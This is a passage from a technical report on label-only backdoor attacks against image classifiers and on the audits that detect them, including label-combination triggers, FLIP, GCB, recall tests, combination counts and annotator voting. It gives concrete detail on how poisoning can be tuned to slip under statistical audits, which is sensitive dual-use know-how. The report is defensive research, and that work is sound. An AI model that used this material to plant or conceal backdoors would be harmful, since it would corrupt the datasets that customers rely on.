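mAP can also miss the damage because it depends on how the model ranks images, not on which objects it reports. Suppose a model ranks the 60 traffic lights in the invented trigger scenes last, below every image without a light, and ranks the other 60 first. Average precision for traffic lights falls from 100 to 55, which lowers mAP by 2.3 points over 20 categories or 0.6 points over 80. But if the model gives the 60 lights a confidence of 0.3, and gives every image without a light less than 0.1, the lights still rank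 above those images. Average precision stays at 100, although the model misses all 60 lights at a reporting threshold of 0.5. A customer who looks at one category should therefore check recall at the threshold the product will use, as well as average precision.

### Repeating the attack with many triggers

Chen and colleagues used one trigger per dataset in these tests. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on Pascal VOC with every label combination that had 4 to 6 percent support. They also measured mAP and compared the results with those of their own attack, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. The table gives means and standard deviations.

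| Dataset | Attack | ASR | mAP | Source-class mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Label combination | 87.5 ± 14.2 | 91.8 ± 1.1 | 74.8 ± 3.1 |
| VOC 2007 | GCB | 67.5 ± 7.2 | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 93.5 ± 0.3 |
| VOC 2012 | Label combination | 85.2 ± 13.0 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 72.6 ± 4.9 |
| VOC 2012 | GCB | 70.1 ± 8.5 | 93.7 ± 0.4 | 93.4 ± 0.3 |

The average attack success rate agrees well with Chen and colleagues' results, but some combinations must have done much worse than average. One standard deviation above the VOC 2007 mean is more than 100 percent, so the rates cannot be spread evenly around the mean. For example, nine triggers at 92 percent and one at 47 percent would give the same mean and standard deviation. An attacker who chooses a combination by support alone may pick one that works poorly.

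The source-class score reveals damage that barely changes the overall score. If it refers to one category, the other 19 categories of VOC 2007 averaged 92.7, and raising the damaged category from 74.8 to that average would add only 0.9 points to the overall mAP. This is consistent with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose loss of 1.5 points could include damage of that size.

The exact loss of accuracy is uncertain for two reasons. Xu and colleagues give no scores for a clean model, so the closest available baseline is GCB. They also don't specify which categories the source-class score covers. For Chen's attack they use "source class" to mean a label combination, so the score may average several categories. They describe all GCB experiments as attacks from every class to one target, so GCB's source-class score could cover 19 of the 20 categories, which would make damage to any one of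 them hard to detect.

### FLIP and the choice of images by trajectory matching

Three other label-only attacks make different trade-offs to limit the loss of accuracy. They were developed mainly on data with one label per image, so they needed another way to pick the images to relabel.

Jha and colleagues start with a pattern that they will later add to test images, such as faint vertical waves. Their method, FLIP, looks for false labels on clean images that will push a model's training in the same direction as images that carry the pattern:

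1. The attacker trains "expert" models on data with a conventional backdoor, where the pattern is on the images and their labels are false. The attacker saves the models' parameters at intervals.
2. From a saved set of parameters θₖ, the attacker takes one training step on the poisoned images, reaching θₖ₊₁, and a separate step on clean images with adjustable labels, reaching φₖ₊₁. An optimiser changes the labels to reduce ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², the distance between the two results relative to the length of the expert's step.
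3. The adjustable labels are soft, meaning that they spread probability over several classes. The attacker scores each image by how far its strongest wrong class exceeds its true one, then gives the highest-scoring images that wrong class as their label.

The number of labels changed in the last step sets the balance between attack success and accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker wanted a ResNet-32 model to classify trucks with the wave pattern as deer. Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer, which is equivalent to Chen and colleagues' method when each image has one label.

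| Labels changed | FLIP: accuracy | FLIP: ASR | Random trucks: accuracy | Random trucks: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.7 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 91.0 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 23.0 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 83.0 | 94.9 |

A clean model was 92.4 percent accurate. For the same number of false labels, the two methods reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so the choice of images affects the attack's success more than the accuracy loss. The attack in the last row is not really a backdoor, because it relabels all 5,000 truck images in the CIFAR-10 training set. That removes the class, so the model presumably classifies trucks as deer with or without the pattern.

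FLIP also concentrates its label flips and accuracy loss in one class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* counted 1,297 truck images among 1,500 flips. That is about 26 percent of the truck class, which gives auditors a specific class to check. In a test by Xu and colleagues, FLIP lowered accuracy by 1.7 percent on average but by 13.3 percent in the source class. With ten equal classes, the source class accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.7 percent.

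The attacker can choose the pattern, but not every pattern works well. With 1,500 changed labels, patches in the four corners succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.9 percent for three altered pixels. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since Jha and colleagues estimate that an attack could take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

The two groups disagree about whether the attacker must know the customer's model. Jha and colleagues reported a 98 percent ASR on ResNet-18 with labels designed for ResNet-32, a network from the same family. When they fine-tuned the last layer of a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, the ASR was 40 percent with 1,500 false labels. Xu and colleagues found an ASR of only 3.4 percent on a vision transformer at a 3 percent poisoning rate, but their version attacked images from every class except the target, which is harder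 than attacking trucks alone. Both results suggest that FLIP is much less effective when the networks differ greatly.

### A score on a few pixels

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses a feature that some images already have as the trigger. In its introductory example, an attacker who relabels every picture taken on a cloudy day could teach a model that clouds mean the false class. The researchers set three requirements for such a feature.

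- Ratio consistency: the share of images with the feature should equal the poisoning rate. A larger share would leave contradictory examples, and with a very small one the model may memorise the images without learning the rule.
- Shortcut priority: the feature must be simple enough for the model to learn it before any other explanation for the false labels.
- Feature sensitivity: a very small edit should be enough to give the feature to an image that lacks it.

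Clouds would fail the last requirement, so the attack uses a weighted sum of pixel values in the bottom right corner of the image. For CIFAR-10 the corner is a 3 × 3 square, and the same nine weights apply to all three colour channels. The attacker scores every training image and sets the threshold so that the top 5 percent have the feature, which guarantees ratio consistency. The score is linear, so the rule is simple and the smallest edit that raises an image above the threshold can be calculated exactly. The attacker makes this edit by adding a multiple of the weights to the corner.

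The researchers reported separate success rates for images that already had the feature and images they had edited to give it to them.

| Data and model | ASR, unedited images with the feature | ASR, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected network | 61.1 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10, SimpleViT | 62.7 | 39.1 |

A high rate in the middle column helps an attacker who waits for a suitable image, but it also means that images that happen to have the feature will often activate the backdoor. If 5 percent of test images outside the backdoor class have the feature, ResNet20 will assign about 4.5 percent of all test images outside that class to it with no attacker present. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as slight, but a customer with a clean model for comparison could notice that many errors.

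The researchers also tried training the weights instead of choosing them at random, so that smaller edits would cross the threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) fell on unedited images, where the backdoor goes off by accident, and rose on edited ones, where it goes off on purpose. Both changes favour concealment. They acknowledge that complicated data augmentation, which alters images during training, could disrupt the pattern and weaken the attack.

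### GCB and a trigger that rarely occurs at full strength

Xu and colleagues want the feature that GCB finds to be separable, which makes it easy to learn. They also want it to occur in the training data (existence) and to have little to do with the classes the model is learning (irrelevancy).

The generator takes an image, its true label and a switch set to 0 or 1, and produces an altered image. It trains alongside a discriminator and a recogniser. The discriminator learns to distinguish altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards variation found in real images. The recogniser learns to predict the switch setting from the altered image, which pushes the generator to make the two settings look different. Because the switch is independent of the label and all three networks receive the label, training encourages the generator to change something that varies within a class,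 such as background colour.

The recogniser then scores the real training images. The attacker relabels those that most resemble images generated with the switch at 1, and at test time runs an image through the generator with the same setting. With 0.1 percent of the training labels falsified, the attack succeeded 98.5 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, where that rate meant 45 false labels, and 45.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-100.

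Natural activation reduces accuracy only slightly because few ordinary images show the feature strongly, and the false labels are meant to be spread across classes. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 225 false labels, an even spread would put 25 in each of the nine other classes, or 0.5 percent of each class. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.2 percent and a maximum of 0.5 percent for any class. Their figures suggest the loss may be larger at higher poisoning rates. The CIFAR-10 model with 1 percent poisoning was 92.6 percent accurate, while a clean model in another of their experiments reached 93.9 percent, though differences in training may explain part of that gap.

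The drawback is that the attacker must be able to alter the image digitally at test time. In the published tests, the generator also received the image's true label. GCB's attack success was 20 points lower than that of label combinations on Pascal VOC 2007 and 15 points lower on Pascal VOC 2012.

### Label combinations by the same criteria

Label combinations meet some of these requirements better than a learned feature and fail others by design.

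| Requirement | Label combinations |
|---|---|
| Existence | Met: the attacker counts real images that contain the trigger |
| Ratio consistency | Met if the attacker relabels every matching image |
| Separability, shortcut priority | Varies: the model must recognise several objects, some of them small |
| Irrelevancy | Not met: the trigger consists of categories the model is learning |
| Feature sensitivity | Not met: a slight edit cannot add a car |

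The failure on irrelevancy explains much of the damage to the source class. In a disappearing attack, each false label removes a real example of the target category. The share of that category's images that contain the whole trigger limits how much the false rule can reduce recall. In the invented dataset, dropping "person" instead of "traffic light" could therefore cause the same number of errors but lower the category's score much less.

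But it would also leave more near misses that contradict the false rule, so an attacker may have to choose between a target that the model learns easily and one whose category score hardly changes.

### Setting off the backdoor on purpose

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* bases an objection on the failure on feature sensitivity. It argues that poisoning label combinations is not a traditional backdoor attack, because the attacker cannot turn an arbitrary clean image into one that triggers the backdoor. The attacker depends on images that already contain the right objects.

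Chen and colleagues had already described how an attacker could create a trigger image by putting all the required objects in it. On a street, a traffic light, a person and a parked car may be enough. The attacker needs no access to the camera or the image file, unlike in the edited versions of the other three attacks. Zhao and colleagues' umbrella videos show that people can stage a trigger successfully, although their attack targeted object detectors and also depended on position.

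Another option is to compose the image on a computer. Chen and colleagues pasted televisions into images, but their results are weak evidence that this works, because the model had trained on similar pasted images.

The objection is right that the attacker has limited control, since they cannot discreetly add a car to someone else's photograph or stop the backdoor from activating in an ordinary street scene. But editing images does not guarantee control either. On CIFAR-10, the edited images in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* worked less than half the time. The scenes in which the model fails matter more to the customer than whether the attack is called a backdoor, and those scenes can be tested.

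### How large a trusted test set must be

The test set must have labels from someone other than the provider under suspicion, or the backdoored model's errors may count as correct answers.

The first check, of recall in each category, would expose the drop from 90 to 50 percent for traffic lights in the invented dataset. If the attacker had instead dropped "person" from the same scenes, again causing 48 new errors, recall for people would fall only from 90 to 82 percent, which a customer might attribute to a difficult test set. Within the trigger scenes, however, recall for people would fall from 90 to 10 percent.

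The customer should therefore also calculate recall for each combination. For every pair or triple of labels, the customer counts how often the model misses each label in test images that contain all of them, and compares this with images that contain the label but lack one of the other objects. If the model misses 10 percent of traffic lights when only a person or only a car is present, but 90 percent when both are, a backdoor is a better explanation than small or distant lights. To look for appearing attacks, the customer counts how often the model reports an absent object in each kind of scene. These checks would not reveal GCB, whose trigger is not a set of objects.

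MS-COCO's pairs and triples give 252,800 possible tests for missed labels, so a rule with a 1 percent false alarm rate would be useless, raising about 2,500 false alarms on a clean model. Suppose the customer has ten test images for each combination and investigates if the model misses the label in at least eight. A clean model with a 10 percent error rate would trigger an investigation in about four of every 10 million tests, which is an average of 0.1 false alarms over all 252,800. A backdoored model with a 90 percent error rate on the trigger combination would be flagged by that combination's test 93 percent of the time.

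Ten images are too few for a weaker model. The clean ML-GCN missed 36.6 percent of traffic lights in trigger scenes. If every label had that error rate, the same rule would produce about 1,700 false alarms. With 20 images and a minimum of 18 misses, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.3, and the rule would still have about a 99 percent chance of catching a model that misses 97.5 percent of the lights. These calculations treat each image as an independent trial, but scenes from the same street or video provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenes.

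The table gives the size of a random test set that has a 95 percent chance of containing enough trigger images.

| Support of the combination | Test images needed for 10 trigger images | Test images needed for 20 trigger images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 310 | about 560 |
| 1.5% | about 1,050 | about 1,860 |
| 0.35% | about 4,490 | about 7,970 |

The public benchmarks contain enough images to test the triggers Chen and colleagues used. Half of VOC 2007 would contain about 250 images with a person and a car, and the roughly 42,000 MS-COCO images outside their training set would contain about 630 with a person, a car and a traffic light. A company that checks its model on 500 images would expect only seven or eight with all three. It could instead collect 20 photographs of each scene in which an error would be dangerous. This takes far less labelling than a random sample but leaves every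 other combination untested.

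## Searching the labels for signs of poisoning

An auditor can check the annotations for signs of poisoning before training, whereas testing for a backdoor with trusted images requires a trained model. The auditor can count label combinations, which doesn't require looking at any images, or compare each label with its image.

### The gap that full relabelling leaves

If an attacker drops a label from every image that contains the trigger, no annotation has the full combination, although all its parts still occur. In the invented 1,000-image dataset, dropping "traffic light" reduces the count for person + car + traffic light from 60 to 0. But 250 images still have the labels person and car, 30 have car and traffic light, and 10 have person and traffic light.

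These counts give an estimate of how many images should have all three labels. Of the 400 images with a car, 250 (62.5 percent) also have a person. If people were equally common in car scenes with and without a traffic light, about 19 of the 30 images labelled with a car and a traffic light would also have a person (30 × 250/400), but none does. The same formula predicts 56 images on the correct labels, close to the actual 60. This check was derived for this report from how the attack works, not taken from a published paper, and its figures come only from the invented dataset.

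The result depends on which of the three labels the auditor holds fixed. The table gives the result for each choice, along with the probability of a count of zero if the other two labels were independent.

| Label held fixed | Predicted before attack (actual: 60) | Predicted after attack (actual: 0) | Probability of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 56 | 19 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Traffic light | 53 | 5 | 0.04% |
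| Person | 29 | 4 | 0.4% |

The attack also removes most of the pairs that include a traffic light, so two of the predictions are low. An auditor should therefore calculate all three versions and follow up the most extreme one.

An ordinary itemset search would miss the gap because it lists only combinations that occur. Apriori counts a triple if all its pairs are common enough, but discards it if its own count is too low. The auditor needs to keep these discarded triples and set a low minimum for pairs. With a minimum of 30 images, the search would drop person + traffic light, which now appears in only 10, and so never count the triple that contains it.

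The gap is even easier to see with a two-label trigger. On Pascal VOC, Chen and colleagues used "person" and "car" as the trigger and removed the "car" label from images that had both. If they relabelled every matching image, as their algorithm specifies, the training file would contain no image with both labels.

An appearing attack leaves the opposite sign. When the attacker adds "truck" to every trigger image, the share of those images labelled with a truck rises from 20 to 100 percent. In scenes with only two of the trigger's objects, the share stays between 12 and 20 percent. A misclassification attack that replaces "traffic light" with "truck" leaves no images labelled with the full trigger combination and raises the number of person-and-car images labelled with a truck from 35 to 83.

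### Chance, natural gaps and partial relabelling

The audit would require 3,160 tests on pairs of MS-COCO's 80 categories and 246,480 on triples, three for each triple. As with the recall tests on a trained model, many results would look suspicious by chance.

The simplest correction divides the usual 5 percent significance level by the number of tests, so a result counts only if its p-value is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In the example, only the version that holds the car fixed passes. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) uses a less strict alternative called α-investing. The auditor starts with an allowance for error, which each test reduces and each discovery partly restores.

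Natural gaps are a bigger problem than chance. People appear with skis and with surfboards, but hardly ever with both, because one needs snow and the other water. If skis and surfboards occurred independently in images of people, some images would contain all three, so their absence from a large dataset would be highly significant. But the pair skis + surfboard is also missing. The auditor can therefore give priority to triples that never occur even though all their pairs do. After the disappearing attack, person + car + traffic light is the only such triple in the invented dataset.

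This filter doesn't work for two-label triggers, so the auditor must judge whether the absence is plausible or compare the counts with another dataset. A label hierarchy, such as the one in the Reuters collection, can also naturally produce rates of 100 percent.

Partial relabelling narrows the gap. The next table holds "car" fixed while the attacker drops "traffic light" from a random share of the 60 trigger images. The last column gives the difference, measured in standard deviations, which must reach about −5.1 to pass the strict test.

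| Share relabelled | Images with all three labels | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 56 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 30 | 38 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 24 | 34 | −2.9 |
| 80% | 12 | 26 | −4.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 19 | −7.3 |

An ideal model learns the false rule once the attacker relabels more than half of the trigger images, so an attacker who relabels between about 50 and 80 percent of them could plant a working backdoor that still passes the strict test. In a dataset ten times as large with the same proportions, the difference at 60 percent relabeled would be about −9, well past the threshold, but natural links between labels would also be statistically significant more often.

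A provider who expects this check could add other false labels to bring the counts back to plausible values, so normal counts don't prove that the labels are correct. These added labels would still conflict with the images.

### Slice finding

Software for debugging models already searches label combinations in a similar way. It looks for slices of a dataset in which a model makes unusually many errors. A slice is the part of the dataset that meets a set of conditions, such as "person present and car present". Chung and colleagues suggest that the same search could score slices by the number of data errors they contain. For a label audit, the auditor would count disagreements between the provider's labels and an independent source instead of the model's errors.

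Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe an exact search based on the pruning used in itemset mining. For a dataset of n examples and a slice S, their score is

w × (average error in S / average error overall − 1) − (1 − w) × (n/|S| − 1)

where |S| is the number of examples in the slice and w is the weight given to errors as opposed to size. The search returns only slices with scores above zero.

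The printed algorithm sets the weight w to 0.5 by default, but no slice can score above zero at that value, so the auditor has to choose a higher one. The ratio of average errors equals the slice's share of all errors multiplied by n/|S|, so at w = 0.5 the score becomes 0.5 × n/|S| × (share − 1), and the share can't exceed 1.

Suppose an independent recogniser's output contradicts the traffic-light label in 80 percent of the 60 falsified images and 2 percent of the others. With w at 0.95, person + car scores 1.85, compared with 0.92 for car and 0.41 for person. The search finds the two trigger labels that the attacker left in place. Because the auditor doesn't know which label the attacker changed, they would have to run the search once for each of the 80 MS-COCO categories.

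Chung and colleagues' tool, Slice Finder, might stop too early. Once a slice passes its tests for significance and effect size (the difference in average error relative to its spread), the tool doesn't report more specific versions of that slice. In the example, car has an effect size of 0.45 and person + car has 0.62. With the threshold at 0.4, the tool would report car and leave out the pair. Sagadeeva and Boehm criticise this rule because it can leave out the slices with the largest errors.

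SliceLine also ignores slices below a minimum size, which by default is 1 percent of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. For the roughly 80,000 MS-COCO images that Chen and colleagues used for training, the minimum is about 800. The search would therefore include their main trigger, which has 1,200 images, but not a combination as rare as the one in their trigger-length experiment, which has 280. *AutoSlicer* (2022) and *HiBug2* (2025) also let the auditor set the minimum size and a maximum number of conditions. The auditor can lower the minimum to include rarer combinations, though the search will then take longer.

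### Comparing labels with images

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, by Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam, tests whether an auditor can find false labels by comparing similar images. It uses FLIP, the label-only method that optimises which labels to change, to falsify 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. The simplest check finds the 20 training images most similar to each image and calculates the share whose labels differ from its own. This share is high for a picture labelled "cat" if most of the similar images are labelled "dog".

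Similarity depends on the features that represent each image. Deep k-NN and other published defences use features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam changed only the features used in the check. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen falsified example scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

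| Source of the features | AUROC, dogs relabelled mainly as cats |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public encoder trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since an auditor with correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that a network trained on correct labels can provide excellent features. The label-trained features in the first row fail because the network has learned to fit the false labels, which moves the features of mislabelled dogs closer to those of cats. The attacker couldn't influence DINOv2's features because its encoder was trained without the labels under audit.

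This advantage applies only to checks that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering ignores labels and looks for a separate group of images within each class. On the class labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features but 0.122 with DINOv2's, because only the poisoned model had learned the trigger that separates the groups.

Dey and Islam's strongest check compares each image with class prototypes, which are the average features of all images with the same label. It measures how much better the image matches another class's prototype than the prototype for its own label. To limit the influence of false labels, a trimmed version leaves out the 20 percent of images in each class that are farthest from the initial prototype, then recalculates the prototype from the rest.

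They deleted the suspicious images and trained new models. The table compares the trimmed prototype check with SPECTRE, a defence that looks for outliers in a poisoned model's features. Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
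| Truck to deer | Prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat | Prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

Both defences stopped the truck attack, but SPECTRE deleted a fifth of the training data. To catch 90 percent of the false labels in that attack, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the prototype check. The difference is smaller if SPECTRE is given the attacker's target class, which a real auditor wouldn't have. With that information, it caught 83 percent of the false labels in the dog attack and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images, while the prototype check caught 90 percent and deleted 2,082.

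The encoder took about 278 seconds to process the 50,000 images, and training the model took 3,372 seconds. The whole process, including retraining, took about 8 percent longer than training once. SPECTRE doubled the time because it needs a trained model before it can start.

### A better detection score can give a worse model

To compare the checks fairly, Dey and Islam used each one to delete the same number of images, 2,728 in the dog attack. The table includes AUPRC, a score that gives more weight to the examples ranked most suspicious.

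| Check | AUROC | AUPRC | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour labels | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Confident learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a higher AUROC than trimmed prototypes but left the attack success rate more than twice as high. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, most of which are easy to classify, while deletion removes only the few thousand most suspicious. The 2.7-point gap between the two prototype checks is weaker evidence of a real difference, because the attack success rate varied by about 2.5 points between training runs of the trimmed version.

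The ranking also changed when the attacker knew which check the auditor would use. Against an attack designed to evade it, the prototype check found only 1.4 percent of the false labels, while the neighbour check found 58.5 percent of them. The neighbour check was harder to evade because few false labels could agree with the images around them. But after retraining, switching to a check that the attacker had not targeted did not clearly reduce attack success. This attacker chose which images to relabel but did not re-optimise the whole attack, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

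An auditor can estimate this risk by counting the images of one class that would look ordinary with another class's label. For truck to deer the count was 0, and the audit stopped the attack. For the three other class pairs tested, the counts were 72, 82 and 265, and about a quarter of the attack's success remained each time. The count was therefore useful for identifying pairs where some of the attack might survive, but it did not predict how much, and only one pair had a count of zero. DINOv2 was also already good at recognising CIFAR-10's classes, and similar images might not group together so neatly in medical scans or satellite pictures.

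### Several labels per image

These results may not carry over to multi-label data. On CIFAR-10, FLIP changed about a quarter of the truck labels, so most trucks near a falsified one still had the right label. A label-combination attack can change the labels of every image that has the trigger combination, in which case the nearest neighbours have the same error.

Suppose the encoder groups the invented street scenes by their people and cars and gives little weight to traffic lights. Before the attack, about 5 of a scene's 20 neighbours would have the label "traffic light", so a correct "traffic light" label would disagree with about 15 neighbours. After the attack, no scene in the group would have the label, so a falsified image would agree with all 20. The check would therefore rate the correct labels as more suspicious than the false ones.

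The auditor could avoid this by training a classifier without any images that have the suspect combination. To check scenes with a person and a car, a program would train a small traffic-light classifier on features from the other 750 images, 60 of which still have the traffic-light label, and apply it to the 250 person-and-car scenes. The classifier can't learn the false rule because its training data contains no examples of the rule. If it finds dozens of traffic lights where the provider reported none, someone should inspect those images.

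The classifier might still work poorly in scenes unlike those it was trained on, and features of a whole photograph may not capture a small light. Features from parts of the image could help, especially when the dataset has bounding boxes.

### Confident learning for multi-label data

Confident learning trains a classifier on the given labels and uses its predictions for images left out of training to estimate how often each true label is recorded as a particular wrong one. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to multi-label data by running a yes-or-no test for each category and flagging an image if any of its labels fails. This avoids treating every combination as a separate class, which would require up to 2ᴷ classes for K categories.

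The researchers also rank images for review. If the classifier gives a probability p that a category is present, the score for that label is p when the annotation includes the category and 1 − p when it doesn't. The method sorts an image's scores from high to low and combines them in a moving average, with 80 percent of the weight on each new score. If 79 labels score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the result is 0.27, while an ordinary average would be 0.94 and hide the low score. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the researchers estimated that more than 30,000 images had wrong labels.

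Confident learning is poorly suited to detecting label-combination attacks. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that the method assumes the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the image. In the disappearing example, the overall error rate for traffic lights is 50 percent, but the annotation is wrong for every traffic light that appears with both a person and a car and correct for all the others.

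Leaving images out of training at random, as is usual, adds to the problem. If a program divides the images into five random groups and trains on four at a time, each group will contain trigger images with the same false label. The classifier can learn the backdoor from four groups and predict the same false label in the fifth, which makes that label look correct. Here too, the program would need to leave out all the images with a given label combination together.

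Confident learning can also miss many ordinary mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on 40,000 scanned pages. A manual review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of the pages, but confident learning gave estimated error rates of 2.0 to 6.0 percent, depending on the model. With default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Each page had only one label, so the results could differ for multi-label data.

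### How many labels are wrong without an attack

An auditor needs to know how many labeling errors to expect in a dataset that hasn't been poisoned. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had several public datasets annotated again. Their expert review found that the original labels missed 13.1 percent of visible objects in MS-COCO and 18.6 percent in Pascal VOC. Wrong categories were much rarer, at 3.9 and 1.4 percent. The missing labels in a disappearing attack therefore look like the most common kind of accidental error.

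But these rates count individual objects. If an annotator marks four people and overlooks a fifth, the image still correctly has the label "person". *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked image-level labels for 500 MS-COCO photographs. Of the labels marking an object as present, 9.3 percent were wrong and 13.8 percent were ambiguous. Of those marking an object as absent, 1.7 percent were wrong overall, and 2.2 percent were wrong for objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

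The last figure is the most useful comparison for the street scenes. After the disappearing attack, the label "traffic light" is wrongly missing from 60 (24 percent) of the 250 images labelled with a person and a car, about 11 times the natural rate. An auditor could check 50 of these images by hand and investigate further if five or more wrongly lack the label. If the errors were independent, this rule would raise a false alarm about 0.5 percent of the time at the natural rate and would detect the attack more than 99 percent of the time.

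The size of unlabeled objects can also help distinguish poisoning from honest mistakes. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that at least 80 percent of annotators agreed on, the number of missing MS-COCO objects fell from 16,219 to 2,685, so most honest omissions involved small or doubtful objects. An attacker who relabels every trigger image also removes the labels of large, obvious traffic lights.

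Existing tools find real omissions less reliably than artificial ones. Penquitt and colleagues' best method simply took the objects that a detector reported but the annotations lacked, and ranked them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting on MS-COCO, 38 percent of its flags were real errors, and it found 51 percent of all errors. ObjectLab, a specialised tool, found 28 percent at its own best setting.

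### Asking a vision-language model

An auditor can also use a model that processes both images and text to check whether each label fits its image. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. For each training image, they calculated −log p, where p is the probability CLIP gave the provider's label. A high value means the label and image don't match.

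They then used these scores and CLIP's predictions to retrain a poisoned model. On CIFAR-10 with 5 percent poisoning, the success rate of FLIP fell from 99.2 to 0.5 percent, and that of GCB, the attack based on a learned natural feature, from 100 to 0 percent. The success rate was still 0.7 percent when they used a version of CLIP that was only 7.5 percent accurate, so the retraining must have contributed to the result, not just the label check.

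For multi-label data, the auditor would have to ask a separate question about each category, such as "Is there a person in the image?" Neuhaus and Hein's benchmark uses this format. One of the better models, InternVL2.5-78B, found 93.4 percent of the objects present according to the corrected labels. Measured against the original labels, it wrongly reported 0.8 percent of randomly chosen absent objects as present, but 7.5 percent of absent objects that often appear with the others in the picture. Newer models may do better.

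Even the lower rate, 0.8 percent, would produce too many flags to check one by one. Every MS-COCO image lacks at least 62 of the 80 categories, so a training set of 80,000 images has about 5 million absent labels. The model would wrongly flag about 40,000 of them, while the attacker falsified only about 1,200.

Grouping the flags by combination makes them more useful. In the invented dataset, the model would correctly flag about 56 of the 60 missing traffic-light labels in person-and-car scenes. At the higher error rate, it would also wrongly flag about 14 of the 190 scenes that have no traffic light. Together, these 70 flags cover 28 percent of the 250 images, compared with the 7.5 percent expected from the model's mistakes alone. The comparison must use the higher error rate because a model that has learned to associate traffic lights with people and cars can make mistakes that look like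 poisoning.

### Several annotators per image

Repeated annotation limits what one dishonest person can do. Suppose 20 percent of annotators are malicious, each image goes to three annotators chosen independently, and the majority decides. If the malicious annotators all give the same false answer and honest ones make no mistakes, they control the result when at least two of the three are malicious:

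3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The false label therefore wins on 10.4 percent of trigger images, compared with 20 percent when one person labels each image. With five annotators the figure is 5.8 percent, and with 11, the minimum that Penquitt and colleagues used to decide an object's category, it is 1.2 percent. All these rates are well below the 50 percent of trigger images that an attacker must relabel to fool an ideal model.

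Majority voting depends on the votes being independent. If one dishonest company supplies all three, the extra votes provide no protection. Malicious annotators may also be able to choose their tasks and concentrate on street scenes. If they make up 60 percent of annotators there, majority voting increases the share of labels they control from 60 to 64.8 percent.

Other voting rules protect against different attacks. If an image receives a label whenever any of the three annotators reports it, an omission succeeds only when all three are malicious, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. But a single malicious annotator could then add a false label, and 48.8 percent of images would have at least one malicious annotator. Penquitt and colleagues combined the two approaches to improve accuracy. Successive annotators added objects that earlier ones had missed, and a larger group then voted on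 each object's category.

The individual votes are also evidence. If three annotators label each image and 20 percent of annotators are malicious, 48 percent of trigger images would have a split vote on the traffic light. An auditor who has the individual votes, not just the majority result, can look for combinations with unusually many splits, and for annotators who miss traffic lights only when a person and a car are also present.

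Reviewers should not see the provider's labels while they work, because Penquitt and colleagues found that people tend to accept a suggested category when they are unsure. For kitchen objects in MS-COCO, suggesting a category raised the average probability assigned to it by 16.8 percentage points.

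## Finding and removing the backdoor in a trained model

A customer with a finished model can look for a backdoor in it, or retrain it to try to remove one. Testing every label combination on trusted images is one option, but it requires many labelled scenes. Most other defences need fewer trusted labels and do not require the defender to guess which objects matter, but they depend on an assumption about what a trigger looks like or how a model responds to it.

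### Why a defence needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without such an assumption nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. That requires a description of normal data, but no good formal description of photographs exists.

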